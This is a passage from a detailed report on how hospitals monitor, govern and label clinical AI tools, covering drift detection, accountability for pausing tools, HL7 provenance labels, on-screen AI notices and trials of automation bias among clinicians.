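San Diego's language model helps with SEP-1, a US quality measure for sepsis care that takes 63 steps to complete. Noori and colleagues compared the model's seven answers to each question and measured how often pairs of answers matched. If six answers are "yes" and one is "no", 15 of the 21 possible pairs match, so agreement is 71%.

The average was 95.4%, and the model gave the same answer every time for 83.6% of patient-question pairs. It was completely consistent about whether a patient was pregnant, but less consistent about whether the notes described an infection (86.4%) or severe sepsis (88.4%), questions that take more interpretation.

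However, a model that misreads a note the same way seven times will score 100%, so the figure is more useful for deciding what a person should check than for measuring accuracy. A reviewer with an hour would do better to spend it on the infection questions than on the pregnancy ones, while still checking a few unanimous answers in case the model is consistently wrong.

Stanford has gone further by comparing its model's text with patients' records. In September 2025 it opened ChatEHR, its chat tool, to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians, and 1,075 people completed the training video and became routine users. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 23,000 sessions in the first three months. It also reports 16,427 conversations and 23,633 answers between 9 September and 1 December, so the "sessions" figure may be closer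 to a count of answers than of conversations.

Users can rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down. Only about 5% of users do, and two-thirds of their ratings are positive. This group is too small and self-selected to show how often the tool is wrong, and a physician who misses an error may well give the answer a thumbs up.

For a better estimate, Shah and colleagues checked the 719 summaries in a 10% sample of the logged conversations. They used a method that splits each summary into separate claims and checks whether the patient's record supports each one. On average, a summary had 2.33 unsupported claims. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted it, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5.

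Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. An earlier sample from July 2025 averaged 2.49 per summary, and a manual review found that the model often confused the order of events, mixed up numbers, or credited an action to the wrong person.

If the later sample is typical, ChatEHR wrote about 7,100 summaries in those twelve weeks, containing roughly 16,500 unsupported claims. The number of claims that mattered is much harder to estimate, because some were probably trivial and the count doesn't include what physicians did after reading the summaries.

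The method also can't find omissions, so Dr. Varga's draft could have received a perfect score.

Stanford has an easier job with what it calls automations, in which a model performs one fixed task. One of them looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians can say whether they agree with each suggestion. They agreed with 81%. The hospital also tracks what happens to the patients, and 20% of those whom clinicians confirmed were later referred to inpatient hospice care. For each new automation, staff build a set of test cases with answers from clinicians and rerun those cases whenever the underlying model changes, which can reveal a bad update before anyone on the wards reports a problem.

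### When the numbers deserve a closer look

These logs are too long to read line by line. At ten seconds per record, one person would need 622 hours to read the Bern log alone. Hospitals need some way to decide when to look. They could check the logs after a complaint, when the model version changes, or when a statistic moves too far from its usual value.

Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation, uses a model to rank chronically ill patients by their risk of going into hospital, so that nurses can follow up those at highest risk. In mid-2023, its monitoring software detected a shift in one of the model's inputs, the level of a blood enzyme called lactate dehydrogenase. Staff investigated and found that the readings had changed because the laboratories had switched to a new test kit in March, not because the patients' health had changed.

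The harm would have been small in this case. Noori and colleagues report that, 18 months after the switch, the new kit would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. The same shift in a more important input could have been serious. The cause was in the laboratory, so an investigator who could examine only the model would never have found it.

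A simple threshold works well for a large, sudden change. It's less good at catching a small change that persists, because each measurement looks normal by itself. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method designed for this. It adds up how far each new measurement is above its usual value, after subtracting a small allowance for random variation:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here Sₜ is the running total, xₜ is the new measurement, μ is its usual value and k is the allowance. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results doesn't hide a later problem. When the total exceeds a chosen limit, the software raises a warning.

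In Bern, the measurement was the gap between BEACON's AUROC for male and female patients, calculated every 18 days. The allowance was half a standard deviation and the limit was four standard deviations, or 0.225, so one standard deviation must have been about 0.056 and the allowance about 0.028. The following table applies these settings to two invented hospitals. It assumes a usual gap of 0.05, so each period adds the gap minus 0.078 (the usual gap plus the allowance).

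| Period | Hospital A: gap | Hospital A: total | Hospital B: gap | Hospital B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.232 (warning) | 0.14 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.204 | 0.14 | 0.186 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.176 | 0.14 | 0.248 (warning) |

Hospital A has one very bad period and then returns to normal. No single result at Hospital B looks alarming, since 0.14 is less than two standard deviations above the usual gap, but its problem persists. CUSUM catches the problem in the fourth period, 72 days after it began, which is a long time if patients are coming to harm.

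The real result in Bern resembled Hospital A's. The gap peaked at 0.311 in early February 2026, and the total briefly reached 0.231 and then fell. Noori and colleagues think the spike probably came from the small number of patients in each period. This is plausible because the pilot had only 64 female patients, or about eleven in each of the six periods.

Another reason to be careful with this warning is that the researchers calculated the usual gap and the standard deviation from only the first two periods, far too few to give a reliable standard deviation. If those two gaps had been closer together, the limit would have been lower and the warnings more frequent. A hospital that wants to use CUSUM for real decisions should first collect a longer baseline.

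Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose thresholds that a hospital could start from. Two of them use the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of an input has moved. They would investigate when the index exceeds 0.1 and retrain the model when it exceeds 0.2. For example, if the share of patients with an enzyme level above a certain value rises from 50% to 70%, the index is about 0.17, so they would investigate but not retrain. They would also review any model whose AUROC falls by more than 5%.

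Al-Horani and Tadesse propose three alert levels: yellow to investigate, orange to recalibrate and red to return to an earlier version. A person would review the clinical impact and the cause before the hospital acts. Each hospital would need to adjust these proposals, which are not based on results from hospitals that have used them.

Human review is essential here. The New York model's AUROC, for example, fell by up to 13% in severe weather, well beyond the 5% threshold. Reverting to an earlier version probably wouldn't help, because that version would have no information about the storm either. The sensible response is to tell schedulers not to trust the scores that day.

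All of these methods compare the present with an earlier baseline, so they can miss a fault that was there from the start. BEACON's trouble with stale data may have been such a fault. The problem behind Dr. Varga's summary was another, if the drafting tool had never received the night physicians' notes. In that case, no statistic would have changed, and someone had to notice a bad summary and ask why.

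Tracking more statistics also produces more false warnings. If a hospital tracks five measures for each of 20 tools, and each measure has a 1% chance of a false warning each month, staff will get about one false warning a month, which somebody has to investigate. Alert fatigue can affect the people who watch the dashboards as well as the clinicians on the wards.

### Who investigates, and who can switch off a tool

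Noori and colleagues write that a log needs a clear owner and a defined review process, but the MedLog protocol supplies neither. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, goes into more detail. It draws on a workshop and on conversations with health systems, developers and regulators.

One recommendation is to give every clinical AI tool two owners inside the hospital. The business owner knows the clinical work that the tool affects, and the technology owner knows the tool. A hospital that buys its software still needs a technology owner, and some appoint a member of the IT staff. A separate governance team should oversee the people who deploy the tool, and preferably include none of them. This separation makes sense because the clinician who championed a drafting tool may be slow to conclude that it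 isn't working.

The hospital also needs a searchable inventory of its AI tools that names the person accountable for each. Otherwise, a warning may not reach anyone responsible for the tool. Joyce and colleagues add that responsibility has to pass to someone else when the accountable person changes jobs, which is easy to forget in a large organisation.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who correct single outputs and people who look for patterns. In its radiology example, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report, while safety officers watch for a decline in the model's performance across many patients. A compliance officer may also check that the hospital meets its legal and contractual obligations.

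They warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A safety officer who can see that a model is failing but must wait three weeks for a committee to meet is in roughly that position.

Duke Health tries to avoid this by using the safety reporting system that its staff already know. When a report of possible harm is flagged for AI involvement, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the tool's owners join the ordinary safety review. The reviewer records the severity, the cause and the repair, and serious cases go to the leaders of AI governance. Concerns that aren't safety events, such as a confusing screen, go into a separate repository. Dashboards show leaders how many issues each tool has had and how serious they were.

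In the pneumonia patient's case, Dr. Varga's comment is in the AI event log, where perhaps nobody reads it. If she also files a safety report and flags it, the reviewers have to look at the case. The technology owner might then trace the omission to the list of note types that the tool receives, which leaves out night notes. The business owner, who knows the wards, might point out that night notes are often the only place where staff describe a sudden reaction.

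The patient hasn't received penicillin since, so this is a near miss. Joyce and colleagues say that near misses often outnumber harmful events and are valuable for finding weaknesses in a system. They also point out that patients often notice safety problems before anyone else but usually can't see that an AI tool was involved. The man with pneumonia could have reported that his summary was wrong, but would have had no reason to mention the drafting tool.

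While it fixes the list, the hospital has to decide whether to leave the tool on and warn physicians about night notes, turn it off for patients who have one, or turn it off for everyone. Staff can use the log to count how many other drafts were missing a night note. A warning may be enough if there were three, but if there were 300, somebody should be able to stop the tool that afternoon.

Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to settle these questions before launch, in a plan that sets safety thresholds, names the person accountable for final decisions, and describes how staff will do the work while the tool is off. They let each hospital choose that person. One good arrangement would let either owner pause a tool immediately but require the governance team's approval to restart it. Wrongly leaving the drafting tool running could harm a patient, which is much worse than the extra typing physicians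 would do if it were paused unnecessarily.

The trade-off is different for a tool like BEACON, because if a doctor switches it off in the middle of the night, the unit loses the correct alarms along with the misleading scores. It may be better to keep it running and show the age of the last lactate result beside the risk score.

It isn't clear how many hospitals have arrangements like these. Joyce and colleagues say that clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking. One of their examples, Bryan Health, has five specialist groups that each assess a proposed tool with a list of 12 questions, but it was still working out its criteria for monitoring tools after launch. Duke's system is more complete, although Economou works for the Duke programme that she and her co-authors describe, and they don't report how many faults it has found.

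### Does anyone have time to read the dashboards?

In *AI in Clinical Practice*, Lee, an emergency physician and health IT consultant, doubts that monitoring after launch usually accomplishes much. One of his slides at a National Academies workshop in April 2026 contrasted the safeguards hospitals claim to have with what happens in reality. He described monitoring as "Dashboards no one has staff to act on."

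He gave no data for this, and the available survey figures don't show whether he is right. At the same workshop, Jodyn Platt, who studies health AI at the University of Michigan, reported that 65% of hospitals use AI, 65% evaluate it for accuracy and 44% evaluate it for bias. A hospital could count as evaluating a model if it tested it once before launch and never checked it again. The figures also don't show how many staff a hospital has for evaluation, or whether anyone has ever changed a tool because of the results.

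In a few clear cases, someone acted on what monitoring showed. Bern suppressed its first-hour alarms, and Clalit's staff traced a strange shift in the data to a test kit. Stanford's leaders reviewed the results of the ChatEHR pilot before they allowed a wider launch.

But these are large organisations with research teams. The MedLog paper has more than 50 authors, and Stanford's data scientists work inside its IT department, with easy access to faculty and students. Even if Lee's criticism is wrong about Stanford, it could still apply to a hospital with 80 beds and two people in IT. Joyce and colleagues similarly warn that a shortage of money and AI expertise could widen the gap between rich and poor health systems.

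Checking summaries is harder for small hospitals because they need nearly as large a sample as big hospitals but have far fewer people to review it. Suppose a clinician needs ten minutes to check one summary against the chart. Checking 719 summaries, the number in the ChatEHR study, would take about 120 hours, or ten hours a week for twelve weeks. A hospital a tenth the size of Stanford can't cut this to one hour a week and get an equally reliable estimate, because precision depends mainly on the number of summaries in the sample.

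Noori and colleagues suggest that AI agents could review the logs and pass suspicious cases to people, so that the human workload wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of records. They didn't test this in the pilots. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, told the workshop that a team there is building language models to find serious safety events in physicians' comments on AI scribes. She described a case in which a scribe had written "Continue tacrolimus" after she and her patient had decided to stop the drug. A model could flag such a case quickly if the physician had noticed the mistake and written about it.

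For a hospital with very few staff, the easiest useful steps are probably an AI flag on existing safety reports and a small set of test cases to run after each update. The flag adds little work because safety staff already review the reports. The test cases take time to prepare, but the hospital can reuse them. If they include a few charts with an important fact buried in an unusual type of note, the hospital may also find the kind of omission that Dr. Varga missed.

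## How does a screen show that AI was involved?

The EHR could easily display the banner above Dr. Varga's draft because it had just called the drafting tool. But the family doctor's software receives a discharge summary in ordinary sentences, which look the same whether a physician or a model wrote them. It can display a notice only if the data include some mark of AI involvement.

HL7, the organisation that maintains the FHIR standard, has drafted a common format for these marks. Its guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, combines a short label with an optional provenance record. Systems that follow the guide must attach the label to any data that AI has influenced.

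### A label in the data

The label is the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It goes in `meta.security`, a field at the top of every FHIR resource, so a program can check for it the same way in a laboratory result or a care plan. The label is in a security field because HL7 counts integrity as part of security, and integrity includes whether data are reliable and where they came from.

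The AIAST code means that AI produced or changed at least part of the resource. Even one AI-written sentence in a ten-page report requires it. The code doesn't show how large that part is, which model was involved, or whether anyone checked the result. A system can mark the exact part by adding a second label to a single element, such as the conclusion of a laboratory report.

In Dr. Varga's summary, the tool wrote the hospital course, but the EHR filled in the allergies from the patient's allergy list. A labelled version might look like this, in simplified form:

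```
{
  "resourceType": "Composition",
  "title": "Discharge summary",
  "meta": { "security": ["AIAST", "PROCESSINLINE"] },
  "section": [
    { "title": "Hospital course",
      "label": "AIAST",
      "text": "Day 2: ampicillin stopped, levofloxacin started ..." },
    { "title": "Allergies",
      "text": "None recorded" }
  ]
}
```

The code PROCESSINLINE tells a program to look for more labels further down, and the program finds one on the hospital course section. The allergies section has no label, but it is wrong because the night physician never updated the list. A reader who checked only the AI-written part would miss this error.

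The system that creates the data has to declare that AI was involved. HL7 offers no way to detect undeclared AI text, so if Dr. Varga had pasted in a paragraph from a chatbot on her phone, the EHR would have treated it as her own typing. A missing label may mean that no AI was involved, that nobody declared it, or that the software doesn't follow the guide.

### From the label to an "AI assisted" marker

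The provenance record is a separate FHIR resource that points to the data it describes. For the pneumonia summary, it might contain the following:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Target | Hospital course in the discharge summary of patient 4471 |
| Time | 11:02:34 |
| Reason | AIAST |
| Author | Hospital-course drafter, version 3.2, with a link to its model card |
| Verifier | Dr. Varga |
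| Inputs | Instruction template 12; problem list; coded events; 11 notes |

Malte Sussdorff, an engineer at the German company cognovis, is building a screen that uses both parts of the guide. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), a write-up of an online meeting in August, describes the design. Any field that AI has contributed to gets a small "AI assisted" marker, and clicking it opens the provenance record. Two German practices with about ten doctors were already using Sussdorff's provenance records. The marker was still under construction, and he did not decide to add the AIAST label until the meeting.

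If the family doctor had similar software, it would find the label on the hospital course and put the marker beside that heading. When he clicked the marker, the software would search for provenance records whose target was this section and display the one above. He would learn that a model had written the text from 11 notes and that Dr. Varga had approved it. He probably wouldn't learn that a note was missing, because the record lists only the notes the model received.

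The verifier entry could make him less careful. HL7 suggests that a reader might scrutinize human-verified output less, which is reasonable if the verifier checked it well. The entry would show that Dr. Varga approved the summary but not how she checked it, and the access log stays at the hospital.

HL7 had planned to put some information about human review in the label itself. The version it put to a vote had three extra codes, which HL7 defined as follows:

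| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AIRPT | An AI system reported the content |
| CLINAST_AIRPT | A clinician reviewed and asserted content that AI had reported |
| AIAST_CLINRPT | AI asserted the content from information that a clinician had reported |

Under that scheme, Dr. Varga's signature could have changed the code from AIRPT to CLINAST_AIRPT. But HL7 has dropped the codes, which it calls experimental, from the working version, according to its list of later changes. The label alone now can't show a program whether a draft was signed or nobody has checked it, so the program needs the provenance record, which may not exist.

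*German Practice Management FHIR Profiles (R4)* (2026), from Sussdorff's company cognovis, has its own separate codes for AI-generated, AI-assisted, human-reviewed and human-approved content. These codes are more informative than AIAST, but only to software that recognises them.

A provenance record overlaps with an AI event log, since both can include the model, the user and the inputs. HL7 explains the difference with the example of an AI system that prepares for a patient's check-up. The system may search the whole medical history, but the provenance record includes only the information it used in its analysis. The log also records the searches and any refused requests for access, so it is better for investigating an omission. However, only the provenance record can go to the family doctor with the summary.

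The guide doesn't explain how to record several models working in sequence. This is a practical problem for ambient scribes, which may use one model to turn speech into text and another to turn the text into a note. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript separately, with its own provenance record and a label for dictated text, before the next model uses it. An investigator can then check whether a wrong drug name came from the transcription or the summary.

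### A standard still in draft

HL7 has put the guide to a vote but hasn't officially published it. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) described it as newly balloted in January. By August the group was working through the comments and aiming to release it as a Standard for Trial Use, HL7's name for a specification that developers can test before it becomes final. Another vote was possible, and the group planned to test the guide at an HL7 event in September. The latest working copy is labelled "1.0.0 - STU 1", but a notice at the top states that it is not an authorised publication.

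Developers can already build on the draft, as the German practices show, but the details may change, and the rule on labels already has. An earlier draft from HL7 strongly recommended the label without requiring it, because labels might have adverse effects in some settings. John Moehrke, a co-chair of HL7's security group, came to favour a compulsory label. He argued at the August meeting that without a label, software has to keep searching for provenance records in case any exist. The working copy now requires the label every time.

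### How labels get lost

An AIAST label is attached to a resource or an element, not to the text inside it. When a clinician copies a paragraph into another note, the label is not copied with it unless the EHR tracks pasted text. Labels would often be lost this way, because clinicians copy a great deal from old notes.

Suppose the man with pneumonia comes back three weeks later with chest pain, and an emergency physician pastes Dr. Varga's hospital course into the new admission note. That note has no AI label, so the next reader assumes a colleague wrote the paragraph. If a drafting tool later summarises the second stay, its summary gets its own label. The summary's provenance record lists the admission note as an input, but nothing shows that another model wrote part of that note.

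Software that filters out AI content would make the same mistake and let the pasted paragraph through. HL7 expects this kind of filtering in some programs that advise on medication, which would use only data that people have asserted, and in the training of new models, where developers would leave out AI-influenced data.

Labels can also disappear when a document leaves the hospital. HL7's guide doesn't yet cover HL7 v2 or CDA, two older formats for exchanging health data. US certification rules keep their requirements for sending patient summaries in a form of CDA until January 2030, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), so CDA will remain in use for some time. A hospital that converts Dr. Varga's summary into an older format could lose the label, and a printed or faxed copy won't include it.

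If the family doctor's office receives a PDF, it might use a second AI system to turn the document back into FHIR data. All of that data would need an AIAST label, even the parts a person wrote. The provenance record would list the PDF and the system that read it, but not the drafting tool. The label would be accurate but of little help in finding out who wrote the hospital course.

A summary can also arrive with its label intact and still look the same on screen as an unlabelled one. HL7 requires receiving software to be able to recognise the label, but not to show it to the clinician.

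### When does an edited draft stop being AI content?

*AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a member of the HL7 project, calls data AI-authored if the model did everything, AI-recommended if the model proposed something and a person approved it, and AI-assisted if a person was the main author, with some help from the model. Dr. Varga's summary was AI-recommended. If she had deleted most of the draft and written her own, it would have been AI-assisted.

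Counting how many of the AI's words remain in a note isn't a reliable way to decide how to label it, because a high count could mean that the draft was good or that the clinician barely read it. Abridge, which makes an ambient scribe, reports that clinicians keep 85% of the content the tool drafts, according to WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University in St. Louis.

The number of changed words also doesn't measure how much risk remains. Dr. Varga could have rewritten 280 of the draft's 312 words, about 90%, and still kept the sentence about the antibiotic change without finding out the reason for it. She could also have corrected the most serious fault by adding six words, "after hives and wheezing from ampicillin", while keeping everything the model wrote.

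HL7's answer is that an edited draft never stops being AI content. Even a report with a clinician as its author must have the label if AI helped. This is sensible for the data. If the hospital discovers that the drafting tool misses drug reactions, it needs to find the heavily edited summaries too, because a physician can't correct an omission she didn't notice. (The label narrows the search to AI-influenced documents, but only a provenance record or a log identifies those from that tool.)

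If the screen followed the same rule and most notes in a hospital had some help from AI, most would have the same marker, and clinicians would have little reason to look at it. A hospital could keep the label in the data permanently and show more specific words on the screen, such as "AI draft, not yet signed", "AI draft, signed by Dr. Varga" and "Written by Dr. Varga with AI help". The software can't make these distinctions from AIAST alone, so it would need provenance records or extra codes like the German ones.

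### The forms a notice can take

The table below lists a hospital's main choices. The wording is only a suggestion, except for "AI assisted" and the banner from Dr. Varga's hospital.

| Form | Trigger | Placement | Wording | How it goes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent banner | Clinician opens an AI draft | Top of the drafting screen | "AI-generated draft. Review for accuracy before signing." | Disappears at signing |
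| Marker beside an item | Screen displays labelled data | Next to the heading or value | "AI assisted" | Stays with the item |
| Confidence signal | Model returns a result for this patient | Next to the result | "Based on 11 of 12 notes" | Changes with the result |
| Interruptive alert | Score crosses a threshold | In front of the clinician's work | "High risk of sepsis. Choose a response." | Clinician answers or dismisses it |
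| Confirmation at signing | Clinician clicks "Sign" | Between the click and the signature | "I have reviewed the AI-drafted text." | Clinician confirms or goes back |
| Statement in the note | Clinician or software inserts it | In the text itself | "AI helped to write this note." | Stays unless someone deletes it |
| Fault or stale-data notice | Staff find a fault, or an input gets too old | On affected scores and documents | "Last lactate result 22 hours old. Risk may be higher than shown." | Disappears after a repair, a review or a new result |

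**Banners.** A banner is easy to add because it depends only on whether the text is an AI draft. Imaging software has a more specific version. Viz.ai's stroke software, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, notifies a specialist when a brain scan may show a blocked artery and offers a preview on the specialist's phone. The authorisation describes the previews as compressed and not for diagnostic use beyond the notification. The specialist has to view the full images before making decisions about care. A "not for diagnosis" notice on such a preview states a specific limitation and makes the next step obvious, whereas "review for accuracy" leaves Dr. Varga to work out what to review.

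**Markers.** A marker is more precise than a banner because it can distinguish the AI-written hospital course from the allergy list beside it. It also takes up little space, and readers can see the details if they want them. Scout's citations lead to the source note, while the German marker leads to information about how AI produced the text.

A confidence signal changes from one patient to the next. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, can classify a case as indeterminate when the patient's data differ too much from its training data. HL7 has added a place in its guide for the certainty of an AI result, so a hospital could send it with the data.

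A model's own certainty would not have helped Dr. Varga, though, because the drafting tool never received the night note and nothing in its input would have lowered its certainty. A count of the notes would have been more useful. If her screen had shown that the draft used 11 of the 12 notes in the chart, with a link to the missing one, she could have opened the note that recorded the hives and wheezing with one click. The EHR could calculate that count without using the model.

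**Interruptive alerts.** COMPOSER warns emergency nurses through an alert in the EHR, and the nurse chooses a response from a short list. Requiring a response makes sense when a delay could harm the patient and the clinician has something definite to do. It makes less sense for a general reminder that AI wrote a draft, because the clinician can only acknowledge it.

**Confirmation at signing.** Epic says clinicians must review its AI Charting tool's draft notes and suggested orders before the orders are placed, according to Healthcare Dive. Signing is a natural point for this check, but a click doesn't prove that anyone read the text, even when the clinician confirms in good faith.

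Another Epic tool requires a decision earlier. The University of California's tip sheet for clinicians, *AI Text Assistant* (2025), describes software that rewrites text they have already entered. The clinician can accept the new version, adjust it or go back to the original. Hovering over the new text opens a comparison with the old, so a lost detail is fairly easy to spot. A tool that drafts from a whole chart has no single original to compare with the draft.

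A statement about AI use in the text of a note remains after the note is printed, faxed or converted to another format. Northern Light Health's *Use of Auto Text for NLH AI Consent* sets out how emergency clinicians at six hospitals in the system should add one when they use Cleo Health, an ambient scribe. Before signing, the clinician must delete any consent statement that Cleo has added and type a shortcut that inserts the hospital's own. The approved statement says that AI helped to generate the note, that the patient was told about this at the start of the visit and could decline, and that the patient "did not object."

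Northern Light Health recommends placing the statement in the history of the present illness, before the clinical content, where a reader will probably see it. It tells clinicians to avoid additional disclaimers and holds them accountable for accuracy. But the statement doesn't indicate whether anyone checked the note, unlike Stanford's, which records the clinician's review.

Because the wording is fixed, the note will describe the conversation even if a busy physician forgot to have it. If a clinician copies the whole section into a later note, "this visit" will refer to the wrong visit, while copying only the clinical sentences leaves out the statement, just as it would leave out an AIAST label.

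**Fault and stale-data notices.** These notices tell users about a known problem rather than the general possibility of error. For BEACON's stale-data problem in Bern, a notice could appear beside the score once the last lactate result passed a certain age and disappear when a new one arrived. The published account of the pilot describes the problem but doesn't mention such a notice. The hospital would have to choose the age limit carefully, since a low limit would make the notice appear for most stable patients.

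When a hospital finds a fault in an AI model, it needs to put a notice on affected documents that clinicians have already signed. Suppose the hospital learns that its drafting tool never received night notes. Staff could search the provenance records for that tool and put a notice on each summary it drafted: "This draft did not use night notes. Check them for drug reactions." HL7 treats the results of such a search as documents to review, not as documents known to be wrong. A notice in the hospital's EHR won't appear in the family doctor's, so someone may have to phone the doctor about copies that have left the hospital.

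### No shared sign on the screen

These systems have no common convention for showing AI involvement on a screen. HL7's guide would standardise the code in the data, but it doesn't prescribe an icon, colour, wording or position. The wording varies even on paper, as the statements at Stanford and Northern Light Health show. Northern Light Health requires its clinicians to replace the vendor's statement with its own.

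A physician who works at two hospitals could therefore see an "AI assisted" marker at one and a banner that vanishes at signing at the other. An unmarked note at the first hospital might mean that no AI was involved, but at the second the physician couldn't tell, because signed notes lose the banner. Some of this variety is useful, since a stroke preview and a discharge summary need different warnings. But the basic sign that AI wrote or changed something could be the same everywhere, which would make it easier to learn.

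US certification rules are unlikely to produce a common display soon. The rule Legal 500 describes, published in October 2026, drops the requirement for certified EHRs to support "source attributes", facts about how a decision support tool works and where it came from.

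## Do on-screen warnings reduce over-reliance on AI?

A standard label would make AI-written text easier to recognise, but clinicians might not read the text more critically. The best evidence on this comes from experiments with written cases, where researchers know which advice is wrong and can see how clinicians respond to it.

### How wrong advice affects trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes each to diagnose six short written cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each case came with a diagnostic recommendation from ChatGPT-4o that the physician could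 consult or ignore. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six.

Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 5.4 of the six cases, compared with about 4.6 for those given flawed advice.

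About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises new research for physicians. The advice could not have misled participants who never opened it, so its effect on those who read it was probably larger than the average across all participants.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the 14-point drop to automation bias, but part of it may have come from the loss of correct advice. The control group received correct advice on the three altered cases, so even a physician who ignored every flawed recommendation had less help than the controls. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the drop came from losing that help and how much from being misled.

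*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Losing the help of correct suggestions can't explain this drop, because it's hard to believe that any radiologist working alone would be right only one time in five. Experience gave only partial protection, as the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

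### A generic warning that made no measurable difference

The cheapest remedy is a one-sentence warning like the one on Dr. Varga's banner. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT that explained why the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch their answer. One group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

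Students switched in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% rate without the warning, that interval corresponds to a rate of roughly 8% to 32% with it. The warning could have halved or doubled the switching rate without this trial detecting the change, so the paper's title overstates what the data show.

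The students also had little trust in the advice to begin with. Psychologists measure this with the "weight of advice", which is 0 if people ignore an adviser and 1 if they adopt the advice completely. The average here was 0.15, half the 0.30 found in earlier research on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that trust was already so low that the warning could hardly reduce it further. A physician who has signed two hundred good drafts may start with much more trust for a warning to reduce.

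Another difficulty is that the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice contained no clear error for students to accept or catch. The trial therefore measured how willing students were to take advice, which is different from over-reliance. A student who obeyed the warning and checked the case again would have found support for both answers.

The only hint of an effect came from students who kept their original diagnosis. Of those who saw the warning, 60% explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't. The difference may be due to chance (p = 0.059). If it's real, the warning made students think a little harder without changing what they decided.

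### What fixed wording can and can't do

A banner with fixed wording looks the same above good and bad drafts, so Dr. Varga can't use it to tell them apart. She presumably already knows that AI makes mistakes. The banner can help only if it prompts her to check the draft and she finds the fault.

A hypothetical example shows how a warning can increase checking but still leave most errors uncaught. Suppose a drafting tool writes 100 summaries, ten of which contain a serious error, and a physician who checks a faulty summary against the chart finds the error 80% of the time. Without a notice, physicians check 30% of summaries and catch an average of 10 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4 errors. If a banner raises checking to 40% for good and bad summaries alike, they catch 3.2, and on average nine of the ten extra checks are of summaries with no serious error.

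Now suppose the hospital replaces the banner with a case-specific signal that flags 20 summaries, including seven of the ten bad ones. Physicians check 90% of the flagged summaries but only 20% of the rest, because those look safe.

| | No notice | Banner | Case-specific signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked, of 100 | 30 | 40 | 34 |
| Errors caught, of 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Errors caught in the 3 bad summaries without a flag | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

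Physicians catch far more errors with the signal than with the banner, and they do less checking. But on the three bad summaries that the signal misses, they do worse than they would with no notice. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its signal misses an error before it can tell whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

Both kinds of notice can also lead clinicians to reject good output, which this example leaves out. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) gives an idea of how much harm this can do. Clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis, so at most 13 were due to over-reliance.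 When clinicians rejected the AI's advice, their final diagnosis was correct only 31.7% of the time.

A warning that made those clinicians distrust the AI in general could have prevented a few errors but left many more uncorrected. The balance would be different with a less accurate model. Under-reliance isn't rare. In a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases (*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, 2025).

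### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) went on to test a notice that changes with the case. Their preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, at the top of the panel, and a traffic light with a percentage for the recommendation below.

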